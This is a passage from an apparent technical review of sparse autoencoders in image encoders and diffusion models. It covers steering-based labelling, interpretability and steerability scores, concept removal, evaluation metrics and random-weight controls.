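If steering a latent makes a model describe the latent's concept, the description can also serve as a label for the latent. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues tested this idea in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (March 2026), using Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B, two models that combine an image encoder with a language model. They trained an autoencoder with 8,192 latents on a middle layer of each image encoder.

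For each latent, researchers put a blank white image into the encoder and added the latent's decoder direction, multiplied by a fixed number, at every position. Then they asked the language model to describe the image. A white image contains almost nothing to describe, so most of the description should come from the added direction. Random directions of the same length and the directions of other, randomly chosen latents both gave much worse descriptions.

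The standard alternative is to show the language model the five images that activate a latent most and ask what they have in common. Ferrando's group tried two versions, one that hid the patches where the latent was inactive and one that marked its activity with a heat map. They also tried a hybrid that showed the five images and added the latent's direction to their activations.

Two of their measures were the following:

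- **Overlap.** A segmentation model marked the parts of an image that matched the description, and the group compared these with the patches where the latent was active.
- **Detection.** An image generator drew pictures from the description. The score is the probability that the latent is more active on one of them than on a random photograph, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Overlap, Gemma 3 | Detection, Gemma 3 | Overlap, InternVL3 | Detection, InternVL3 |
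|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a blank image | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.220 | 0.655 |
| Top images, inactive patches hidden | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.224 | 0.768 |
| Top images, heat map | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.201 | 0.775 |
| Hybrid, inactive patches hidden | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.228 | 0.823 |
| Hybrid, heat map | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.203 | 0.833 |

Blank-image steering matched the top images on overlap but did clearly worse on detection. The hybrid was best on both measures with the right way of marking the patches. The descriptions from steering improved as the language model grew from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters.

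These measures, like the group's other two, favour top images because they test how well a description predicts where a latent is active. A description could therefore be right about what the latent does to the output and still score poorly.

Steering did better when the top images shared a misleading background or subject. For one latent, the top images led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering led to one of intertwined branches with berries. Ferrando's group looked at the 300 latents with the largest difference in overlap between the two methods. With heat maps, 125 latents in each encoder had a background description from steering and an animal description from the top images. When the group hid the inactive patches instead, the number dropped to 23 for Gemma 3 and 19 for InternVL3. Hiding those patches therefore avoided most of these errors without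 steering, while the hybrid with heat maps still produced 116 and 117 of them.

The new descriptions also weakened an earlier claim about differences between encoders. Thasarathan and colleagues had found latents for depth and converging lines in DINOv2 but not in SigLIP. In Gemma 3's SigLIP encoder, however, Ferrando and colleagues found one latent whose description mentions "converging lines" and another for blurred backgrounds that suggest depth. They call this evidence anecdotal, but it supports the suspicion that a concept missing from one dictionary may still be present in the encoder.

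### Latents that are easy to interpret but not to steer

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, scored the interpretability and steerability of latents separately. For interpretability, they compared a latent's activity across many images with CLIP's ratings of how well different words fit those images, and used the best match. For steerability, they measured how steering the latent affects the complete model's output.

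They studied two versions of LLaVA, one with CLIP and one with DINOv2, and an image generator called UnCLIP. They called a score high if it was above the average for that system:

| System | Neither high | Only interpretability high | Only steerability high | Both high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 36% | 20% | 25% | 19% |
| LLaVA with DINOv2 | 33% | 23% | 24% | 20% |
| UnCLIP | 31% | 15% | 43% | 12% |

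The shares depend on the threshold. When the group used the average steerability of CLIP's neurons as the threshold instead, the share with both scores high in LLaVA with CLIP rose from 19% to 29%.

By these measures, how easy a latent is to interpret barely predicts whether it can steer the output. In LLaVA with CLIP, 39% of latents had high interpretability and 44% had high steerability. If the two were unrelated, about 17% of latents (0.39 × 0.44) would have both, close to the actual 19%. For LLaVA with DINOv2, the same calculation gives 19%, and the actual share is 20%. For UnCLIP, it gives 14%, and the actual share is 12%.

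Steerability also depends on the model that uses the encoder. For 1,329 concepts that had a latent in both LLaVA and UnCLIP, the correlation between steerability scores in the two systems was only 0.06. The systems used different CLIP models and layers, so the comparison isn't exact, but the low correlation is a reason not to treat steerability as a fixed property of a concept.

Kulkarni's group also set each latent to zero and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. Removing a latent with two low scores worsened it about 11 times as much, on average, as removing one that was only interpretable. The latents that researchers understand best may therefore account for a small part of what the autoencoder reconstructs.

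Kulkarni and colleagues then discarded low-scoring latents and trained new ones for concepts from a list. For LLaVA with CLIP, this raised the average interpretability score from 0.154 to 0.244 and the white-image steerability score from 0.203 to 0.250. Selecting latents by steerability alone raised the steerability score to 0.269, but CLIP's ImageNet accuracy on the reconstructions fell from 74.1% to 71.0%. Selecting by both scores kept accuracy at 73.8%.

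### Where to place an autoencoder in an image generator

A diffusion model creates an image from random noise. At each step, a network called the denoiser estimates the noise in the current image, and the program removes some of it. A text prompt or another image guides the process. Stable Diffusion and similar systems do this on a compressed version of the image, then convert the result to pixels.

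Researchers can edit either the information that guides the denoiser or the denoiser's own activations. The first option is simpler if the guidance is a CLIP image vector. In 2024, Gytis Daujotas trained sparse autoencoders on such vectors, changed individual latents and generated images from the edited vectors. The reported edits included changing the time of day or the number of subjects, and moving the subject of one photograph into another. Because the vector summarises the whole image, an edit can add a dog but gives no direct control over where it appears.

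UnCLIP in Kulkarni's comparison also works this way, turning an input image into CLIP activations that guide a version of Stable Diffusion. The group steered it from a white input image, and the outputs ranged from clear pictures of the intended concept to failures. Latents from the ordinary autoencoder tended to give noisier images than the new latents trained for chosen concepts. As the earlier table shows, UnCLIP had the largest share of latents that could steer the output without being easy to interpret, so a user could find a latent that reliably changes the picture but be unable to predict the change from its top images.

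### Autoencoders inside the denoiser

The second option is to train the autoencoder on the denoiser's internal activations. These form a grid, so researchers can edit a latent in only one part of the picture. But the denoiser runs many times per image, so a block with a 16 × 16 grid that runs for 50 steps produces 12,800 activations. The early ones come from an image of almost pure noise, and the late ones from a nearly finished image. In general, early steps settle the layout and later ones add detail, so a latent for the arrangement of objects may matter only at the start, and one for texture only near the end.

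The effects of an edit also accumulate across denoising steps. Changing a latent at the first step gives the denoiser a different image at the second, which can change every later activation. The final picture therefore reflects both the edit and the denoiser's response to it over the remaining steps.

SDXL Turbo reduces this problem because it can generate an image in one to four steps. In *One-Step is Enough*, Viacheslav Surkov, Chris Wendler and colleagues trained autoencoders on what individual transformer blocks in its denoiser add to the activations. They found that one block mainly affects the composition of the image, another adds local detail, and a third affects colour, lighting and style. An edit meant to make an image look like a painting would therefore have little effect in the composition block. Their autoencoders, trained on one-step generation, also worked when the model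 took four steps, and on the slower SDXL base model. This suggests that at least some directions keep their meaning as the noise decreases.

### Removing concepts from a generator

Developers may want a generator to stop producing a particular style or object. They usually retrain some of its weights, which can damage its other abilities. Bartosz Cywiński and Kamil Deja developed an alternative called *SAeUron* in 2025. They trained an autoencoder on activations from many denoising steps, found latents active mainly on the unwanted concept, and suppressed those latents during generation. This left the generator's weights unchanged, and one autoencoder could remove several concepts at once.

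SAeUron performed better than earlier methods on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that measures both whether the targeted style or object is gone and whether the others remain. It was also harder to bypass with prompts designed to bring the removed concept back.

The side effects depend on how well the dictionary separates the concept from similar ones. If a latent responds to both dogs and wolves, suppressing it to remove dogs will also damage pictures of wolves. If dogs are spread over many narrow latents, suppressing only the most active ones may leave some breeds intact. Feature splitting and absorption make both problems more likely.

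Removing a concept this way also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model can still produce the concept if someone runs it without the autoencoder. The method therefore suits a company that controls how its model runs, but not one that publishes the weights.

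## Measuring whether a feature is interpretable

Editing a latent is useful only if its label is right, and researchers have proposed many scores for checking latents in bulk. The scores answer four different questions, and each has its own way of going wrong:

| Question | Common measure | How a meaningless result can still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reconstruction fit the activations? | Explained variance | The dictionary copies the neurons |
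| Do the images that activate a latent resemble one another? | Monosemanticity Score | The latent fires on two nearly identical photographs and nothing else |
| Can a person or a model predict when the latent fires? | Explanation score | The latent follows snow, and the description "polar bear" works because the two occur together |
| Does the latent respond when only the named attribute changes? | Perturbation score | The latent responds to traces left by the image editor |

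### A good fit to the wrong features

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so a good reconstruction can't show that an autoencoder has found them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial activations with known features to test whether autoencoders that reconstruct well also find the true features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation the sum of about 20 of them, with strengths near 1. They then trained four types of autoencoder, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

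When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any decoder direction.

In a second version, features appeared in anywhere from about 3 in a million activations to 6 in 100, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. This fits Peng and colleagues' theory that a dictionary recovers common features first.

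The percentages look less dramatic after accounting for how often each feature occurs. In this distribution, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% produce about 99%. So TopK mainly missed features that very rarely occur, while the other three designs also missed many that matter for reconstruction.

The test's artificial features may also interfere with one another more than real features do. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features shift the reading of another by about 0.45, nearly half its strength. For 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the same calculation gives about 0.26. Korznikov and colleagues argue that real activations would be even harder because real features are correlated, and they may be right. The experiment does show that a dictionary can reach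 an explained variance of 0.7 and still be mostly wrong.

### The Monosemanticity Score

For images, the most common measure of resemblance is the Monosemanticity Score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, the paper in which Pach and colleagues also steered LLaVA. It uses a second image encoder, usually DINOv2, to judge how similar two images are. For one latent, the calculation has three steps:

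1. Record the latent's value on every image in a large set, and rescale the values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the result ãₙ for image n.
2. Compute the cosine similarity sₙₘ between the second encoder's vectors for images n and m.
3. Average the similarities over all pairs of different images, and weight each pair by the product of its two values:

MS = Σ ãₙãₘsₙₘ / Σ ãₙãₘ

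Suppose a latent has the value 1 on two photographs of koalas and 0.5 on one of a hockey player. The koala photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the hockey photograph. The three pairs get weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the score is (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.5. Without the hockey photograph, the score would be 0.9.

The paper's preprint gives a different formula, which divides by the total number of pairs instead of by the sum of the weights. The reported results don't fit that formula, because some latents scored 1.00, which would require them to fire at full strength on every image in the set. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also uses the ratio and gives a faster way to compute it. It calculates the sum over all pairs from the length of a single weighted sum of image vectors, without comparing the images two at a time. For 65,536 images, this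 cut the time from 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds.

The faster method made it practical to train autoencoders to raise the score directly. This training did not target class purity, which Jacquier and colleagues also measured, but class purity still rose in every combination of encoder and autoencoder that Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tested. The largest gain was from 0.152 to 0.723.

Because images are weighted by how strongly they activate a latent, the strongest ones dominate the score. In *MonoLoss*, one latent ranked 426th among the thousands in an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. Its strongest images showed polar bears and ice, but its weaker ones included sports and food.

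The score is also biased towards narrow latents. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka autoencoder on photographs of plants and animals, with nested dictionaries sized to match levels of biological classification. The average score was 0.06 for the first few latents, which tend to be the most general, and 0.24 for those in the outermost level. A latent for "animal" could represent one concept just as consistently as a latent for "koala", but it would score lower because its images would be less alike.

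Finally, the score tends to fall as reconstruction improves. These are results for Matryoshka autoencoders on the last layer of CLIP, where k is the number of latents active per image:

| k | Explained variance | Average Monosemanticity Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.07 |

### The user study and the gap to raw neurons

Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement. They showed people two sets of 16 images, each containing the images that most strongly activate one unit, and asked which set "looks more similar and focused on the same thing". The study had 1,000 questions and 71 participants, and used the majority of three answers to each question. The units included raw CLIP neurons and latents from three autoencoders.

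People chose the set with the higher score in 82.8% of cases in the published paper and 79.0% in the preprint. Agreement rose with the difference between the scores, from 57% when they differed by less than 0.1 to 71% for differences of 0.2 to 0.3 and 100% for differences above 0.8.

The overall figure gives roughly equal weight to each size of score difference, but most comparisons within an autoencoder are harder. Scores there typically have a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.19, so two latents picked at random would usually differ by less than 0.3. For differences that small, the score predicts people's choices only somewhat better than chance. The study therefore supports using the score to separate very coherent latents from incoherent ones, but not to rank latents with similar scores. It asked people to judge resemblance, which the score is designed to measure, rather than to name the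 concept or predict what else would activate the unit.

The paper's main table shows a very large gap between latents and neurons. In each CLIP layer tested, the best raw neuron scored 0.01, while the best latent scored between 0.57 and 1.00. But these are maximums, and a dictionary with 64 times as many units has far more chances to include an extreme one. The averages, which appear in the preprint's appendix, are closer together:

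| Units | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw neurons, all layers | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| BatchTopK latents, layer 11 | 0.61 to 1.00 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| BatchTopK latents, last layer | 0.57 to 1.00 | 0.12 to 0.19 |
| Matryoshka latents, last layer | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.13 to 0.23 |

Even the averages overstate how mixed the neurons are, because of the rescaling in the first step. An inactive latent has the value 0, so an image that doesn't activate it carries no weight. A raw neuron can be positive or negative, so rescaling puts an image on which it is near zero in the middle of the scale, and that image still carries weight.

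A neuron might have the value 3 on ten photographs of koalas, −3 on one other image and 0 on the remaining 989. After rescaling, its value is 1 on the koalas and 0.5 on those 989 images. There are only 45 pairs of koala photographs but almost 490,000 pairs of other images. If the koala pairs have a similarity of 0.9 and all other pairs have 0.01, the neuron scores about 0.01, even though its value is higher on every koala than on any other image. A latent that fires only on the koalas would score 0.9.

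The reported data show this effect. The raw neurons in each layer averaged 0.0135, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004, as expected if the score were just the average similarity of two random images. When Pach and colleagues used CLIP instead of DINOv2 as the second encoder, the neurons' average rose to 0.48 and the latents' averages ranged from 0.52 to 0.63. Human judgements of top images are therefore better evidence that neurons are mixed than the size of the gap between neuron and latent scores.

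### Predicting where a latent fires

A set of similar images may still leave a person unsure what the latent responds to. Chiaburu and colleagues took the test of written descriptions that Bills and colleagues had devised for language models and adapted it to images by turning each picture into text:

1. Train an autoencoder on patch tokens.
2. Cut each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and have LLaVA describe the textures, shapes and colours in each of the 16 squares.
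3. Take the ten images that activate a latent most. Give a language model the captions of five of them, along with the latent's activity in each square, and ask what concept they share.
4. Give the model that concept and the captions of the other five images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activity in each square.
5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activity. This is the latent's explanation score.

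The captions do carry information, since the average score for one autoencoder fell from 0.35 to −0.01 when the group shuffled the captions among the squares. But a caption of a small square often describes only colours and textures, so a latent for a whole object or an unusual shape may score badly because the caption doesn't mention that object or shape.

A survey of 16 participants compared the procedure with people's predictions for two latents, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 images, the language model's scores and the participants' scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The language model did better than the average participant on both latents, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. These results are encouraging, but the sample is too small to show that the procedure works for other kinds of latent, particularly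 as both concepts were easy to describe.

The group then compared seven measures across 27 autoencoders spanning three encoders, three image collections and three designs. Only three pairs of measures correlated strongly, all drawn from the same three measures: the share of active latents, the overlap between decoder directions, and the distance from those directions to the nearest real activation. The explanation score and the Monosemanticity Score did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other measure. The group concluded that no single measure is enough to establish that a latent is interpretable.

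That conclusion is reasonable, but the autoencoders behind it were unusual. The following figures are averages over the nine combinations of encoder and image collection for each design:

| Design | Share of latents active | Explained variance | Explanation score | Monosemanticity Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.006 |

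With 12,288 latents, 50% means about 6,100 are active at once, and 20% means about 2,500. Both exceed the dimension of the activations (384 or 768), so neither design gave a sparse description. The third design selects 100 latents one at a time by matching pursuit. It is the only one that resembles the autoencoders researchers normally interpret, and it had the best explanation scores.

The ReLU dictionaries may also have learned very little. The largest overlap between any two directions was 0.3146 in all three dictionaries for DINOv2. It was 0.2111 in all six for the other two encoders, regardless of the images. Random directions in spaces of 384 and 768 dimensions would give similar values, which suggests that the dictionaries' directions had barely moved from their random starting points.

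The last column has a separate problem because Chiaburu and colleagues used the preprint's formula, which penalises sparsity. Suppose a latent fires at full strength on 1% of images, and these images have an average similarity of 0.9. The ratio gives 0.9, but the preprint's formula divides by the number of all pairs and gives 0.9 × 0.01², or 0.00009. The sparsest design also scored lowest. The values therefore can't be compared with those of Pach and colleagues, and the formula could hide a real relationship between the two interpretability measures. Whether the measures agree for properly sparse autoencoders is still an open question.

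### Matching latents to annotated concepts

If people have already labelled a set of images, researchers can compare latents with the labels directly, without written descriptions. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used two such sets in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. CUB contains photographs of birds with 312 annotated attributes, such as bill colour or breast pattern. COCO contains everyday scenes labelled with 80 types of object.

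They treat a latent as simply on or off for each image. Its precision for an attribute is the share of its activating images that have the attribute, and its recall is the share of images with the attribute that activate it. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A single latent may cover only part of an attribute, so the method can combine several. Suppose photographs 1 to 6 out of ten show birds with red plumage:

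| Latent | Fires on photographs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wings | 1 to 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Red heads | 5 to 7 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Warm colours | 1 to 10 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The procedure first selects the latent for red wings because it has the highest F1. It then sets aside the four photographs this latent explains and looks for the best match to the remaining two. The latent for red heads now scores 0.80 and the one for warm colours only 0.33. The group counts as active when any member fires, so the two latents together cover photographs 1 to 7, with an F1 of 0.92. The search stops when adding another latent no longer improves the result or the group reaches its maximum size, which was three in the main experiments. Klotz and colleagues recommend giving more weight to precision when selecting each latent, because later additions can make up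 for low recall.

Counting a group of latents as active when any of them fires handles feature splitting, but not attributes that depend on a combination of latents. A striped belly could activate one latent for stripes and another for bellies, but a group of those two would also be active for striped wings and plain bellies.

Larger dictionaries have more latents, so some will match an attribute by chance. To correct for this, the group subtracts the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. Groups of latents matched the annotations better than single latents did, but every autoencoder scored well below a supervised linear probe, so the dictionaries isolated only part of the information present in the encoder's activations.

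### Changing one attribute

A latent may match a label because it responds to something else in the picture. For example, a latent that fires on water would match "duck" fairly well. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. In the bird pairs, a plain breast might become spotted while the bird, its pose and the background stay the same. In the COCO pairs, one type of object disappears from the scene. After automatic checks and manual review, they had 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 COCO pairs.

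For each pair, they check whether the latents matched to the changed attribute switch on or off. The perturbation score is

(average change for the added attribute) − (average change for the removed attribute)

where switching on counts as +1, switching off as −1 and no change as 0. Say that 100 pairs turn a plain breast into a spotted one. The group of latents for "spotted" switches on in 40 pairs and off in 5, an average of 0.35. The group for "plain" switches off in 30 and on in 10, an average of −0.20. The score is 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55. For the COCO pairs, where nothing is added, only the second term counts.

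The group compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activity. The perturbation score fell to almost zero for both controls, and the matching score also dropped clearly. The Monosemanticity Score, averaged over all latents, changed little. One likely reason is that a random direction also tends to select images with similar activations. This is a demanding test, because the score was designed to compare individual latents rather than whole dictionaries. Still, an average that barely differs between trained and untrained dictionaries is poor evidence that training worked.

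Matching and response to edits came apart as dictionaries grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. The following patterns are for CLIP:

| Design | Birds | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | Matching improved up to 2,048 latents, response peaked early and then fell sharply | Matching improved, response fell in larger dictionaries |
| BatchTopK | Both peaked at moderate sizes | Matching improved or held steady, response fell in larger dictionaries |
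| JumpReLU | Matching mostly improved, response held steady | Matching improved, response fell only at 4,096 |
| Matryoshka | Both peaked at moderate sizes | Both improved up to about 2,048, but response was lower overall |

A larger dictionary can match the labels better while its matched latents respond less reliably to the attribute itself. On birds, this happened for TopK, and on scenes, it happened for every design except Matryoshka. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes.

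It is unclear how far this applies to larger dictionaries. The largest here had 4,096 latents, compared with 49,152 in Lim and colleagues' PatchSAE. The training set for birds has only about 6,000 photographs, each providing one CLS token, so a large dictionary could come close to memorising it. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, since a similar decline occurred with the much larger COCO collection. The limit of three latents per group may also contribute. When the researchers raised it to 20 for one TopK autoencoder, about half the bird attributes used more than five latents. If a larger dictionary spreads an attribute over many latents, an edit may switch on one outside the group, and the score would count this as no response.

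The edited images are also imperfect. Reviewers rejected about 10% of a sample of bird pairs that the automatic check had passed. But latents matched to unchanged attributes stayed stable, so general traces of editing probably did not produce the scores.

### Partly frozen autoencoders

An untrained autoencoder is an easy control to beat. Korznikov and colleagues built harder ones by training autoencoders in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values:

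- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions never change, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder weights never change. Training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder, so each latent responds to a random direction.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

The main experiments applied autoencoders with 73,728 latents to the middle of Gemma-2-2B. To score interpretability, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each latent and then used it to classify 100 passages, half of which activated the latent. Guessing would score 0.5. The trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one scored 0.88, though the paper's summary lists the scores as 0.90 and 0.87.

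Two other tests covered what the latents can be used for. Probing measures how well the single best latent detects a known concept, such as a person's profession. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as which language people speak there. The results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents show what happens as the decoder loses its freedom to move:

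| Minimum similarity to the starting direction | Largest possible new component | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen decoder) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The second column shows that "soft-frozen" directions are far from random. A direction of length 1 with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has the form 0.8 × start + 0.6 × new, where "new" can be any direction of length 1 perpendicular to the start. Training can therefore give each latent an overlap of about 0.6 with a particular feature, roughly 30 times the typical overlap of about 0.02 between random directions in 2,304 dimensions.

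Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that an arbitrary feature lies within reach of any soft-frozen direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is correct if "within reach" means that the latent's direction could match the feature exactly. But a latent can be useful with a partial match, especially because the rest of its direction is nearly at right angles to most other features.

The control also leaves the encoder unconstrained. The interpretability score depends only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. A soft-frozen autoencoder can therefore score high by learning to detect a concept perfectly, even if its decoder direction for that concept is imprecise. The frozen encoder is a fairer test of the score, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Still, some latents scored that high with random encoder weights, so a dictionary's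 best examples are not a reliable way to judge it.

The results also differ by measure. With the decoder fully frozen, explained variance fell by half and the editing score fell from 0.72 to 0.56, so both measures can distinguish a random dictionary from a trained one. Probing scores hardly changed. With tens of thousands of latents, one will usually correlate with a given concept by chance. In a later layer of the same model, editing scores did not distinguish the trained BatchTopK autoencoder (0.51) from its frozen versions (0.49 to 0.51).

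No single control matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. The paper's summary can suggest otherwise because it takes its figures from different controls. The soft-frozen version came closest on interpretability and editing, and a frozen decoder with better-chosen random directions came closest on probing, at 0.69. Across two models and several designs, the trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

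The trained autoencoders may also have had too little training, and longer training might widen the gap. Each was trained on 500 million tokens, compared with at least 4 billion for those in Gemma Scope. Korznikov's group observed that after a tenth of the training, the decoder directions still had similarities of around 0.8 to their starting points, which led them to design the soft-frozen control.

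### Untrained networks

Another control is to train the autoencoder as usual, but on an untrained network. Thomas Heap and colleagues did this in 2025 using transformers with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues cite the result as evidence that autoencoders find features even in networks that have learned no structure. Bricken and colleagues' experiment with shuffled weights had suggested the same.

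An untrained transformer still passes on information about its input. Two occurrences of the same word start with the same vector, and random layers do not erase the difference between that word and others. A latent can therefore activate consistently on one word and get a high explanation score, even though the network has learned nothing about that word.

There is less evidence from random controls for image encoders. Korznikov and colleagues compared autoencoders for four layers of CLIP with versions with random weights, looking at images that activated each latent at several levels, not just the highest. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 were clearly more coherent than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They judged these examples by eye, without calculating scores. The edited image pairs offer a stricter test, but Klotz and colleagues used it to compare trained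 autoencoders only with a fully untrained one and with random activity, which are both weaker baselines than a partly frozen autoencoder.

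## Whether networks are built the way the method assumes

Scores and edits test latents one at a time. The argument for training a sparse autoencoder in the first place rests on four premises about the network:

1. The network represents each feature as a direction in activation space.
2. Only a few features are active in any one activation.
3. A layer has more features than neurons, so single neurons mix several features.
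4. An autoencoder that reconstructs activations accurately from a few latents will recover the features' directions.

The premises can fail separately. For example, if each neuron already had one meaning, there would be little need for a dictionary, however sparse the activations were.

### The regions an encoder can detect

A latent can isolate a feature only if the activations containing that feature fill a region whose shape the latent can match. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out which shapes each design allows. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation's values exceeds a threshold, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, or half of the plane in two dimensions. TopK keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents active. Which ones it keeps depends on the activation's direction from a central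 point, so their regions are wedges.

Suppose activations form four equally large groups, centred on A = (1, 0), B = (3, 0), C = (−1, 2) and D = (−1, −2). A lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a line. That side can contain B alone, but if it contains A, it also contains at least one other group, so no ReLU latent can respond only to A. With TopK, A and B activate the same latents at different strengths, because they lie in the same direction from the origin.

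Under the linear representation hypothesis, A and B would be one feature at two strengths, so the autoencoder would arguably have missed nothing. But if the network treats A and B as different things, the autoencoder has missed that difference. Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier work on features that depend on an activation's size as well as its direction.

Their own design, SpaDE (short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder), replaces the weighted sums with distances. Each latent has a learned point pᵢ, called a prototype, and its value is

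zᵢ = max(0, −λ‖a − pᵢ‖² − τ)

λ controls how quickly a latent's value falls with distance from its prototype, and the encoder sets τ for each activation so that the values add up to 1. With prototypes at the four centres and λ = 0.5, the activation (1, 0) gives the latents the values 1, 0, 0, 0, and (3, 0) gives 0, 1, 0, 0. The point halfway between them gives 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0. The latent for A is now active only in a patch around its prototype.

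In a two-dimensional experiment, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1 for a group that a straight line could separate from the others, but at most about 0.5 for a group that no straight line could separate. SpaDE scored 1 for both. A second experiment used five groups with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a group's variance only when k was larger than the group's dimension, while the other designs used more latents for groups with more dimensions.

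On DINOv2, SpaDE's best latents also matched ten ImageNet classes more closely than those of the other designs. But these autoencoders had only 200 latents for activations of 768 numbers, far fewer than a normal dictionary has. The task also suited SpaDE, because each photograph belonged to exactly one class. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts, whereas superposition is a hypothesis about features that occur together. They present SpaDE as an example of fitting the encoder to the data, and doubt that any single design is best for every network.

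### Hierarchies and matching pursuit

A defender can also keep the assumption that features are directions and attribute the method's failures to its one-pass encoder. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an autoencoder whose encoder is matching pursuit, the step-by-step search described earlier. Training adjusts the dictionary through the whole sequence of steps.

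The sparse autoencoder that uses matching pursuit was designed for features in hierarchies. Earlier research on language models suggested that the direction for a general feature is at right angles to those for its special cases, while the directions for special cases at the same level can overlap. Matching pursuit suits this arrangement because each step leaves a remainder at right angles to the direction it has just used. After a step accounts for "dog", the next latent is selected to match the remainder, which should still contain the direction for the breed.

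The group tested this on 20 artificial features. Eleven were general, and three of those had three special cases each. ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders merged special cases with their general feature, which is the familiar absorption error. Matryoshka kept the levels apart but made special cases of the same feature point away from one another. Only the matching-pursuit autoencoder recovered both relationships, but it too failed when features within a level overlapped heavily.

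It also explained more variance at the same L0 on CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer. This is weaker evidence, because a search should reconstruct better than a single pass whatever the features are.

A result on CLIP is harder to explain by reconstruction alone. Costa and colleagues trained autoencoders on CLIP's vectors for both images and captions. In the standard designs, most latents responded either to images or to text, even though CLIP is trained to bring the two together. The matching-pursuit autoencoder had many more latents that responded to both. The group suggests that this autoencoder's first steps remove what is specific to images or to text, so later steps can find what the two share.

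If this is right, a network can store features as directions that no single weighted sum can recover. The premise that features are directions would still hold, but most existing autoencoders would be using the wrong encoder.

### Curved concepts

Some concepts, such as temperature and the days of the week, vary continuously or in a cycle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how the language model Llama-3.1-8B represents them. They ran the model on sentences that differed only in the day, year, colour or temperature, and found that the activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds. When they moved an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" group to the centre of the "Thursday" group, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the model uses the positions in between.

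An autoencoder can represent such a curve in two ways. Suppose the seven days lie on a circle of radius 1 around the point (2, 2):

- **Capture.** Two latents, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), reconstruct every day. Both are active every time, and neither stands for a day.
- **Tiling.** Seven latents, each pointing at one day, also reconstruct every day, with only one active at a time.

For a day at (3, 2), the L1 penalty is 5λ with capture, where two features give the day's coordinates, and 3.6λ with tiling, where each day has its own feature. The penalty therefore favours seven separate day detectors, none of which shows that the days form a circle.

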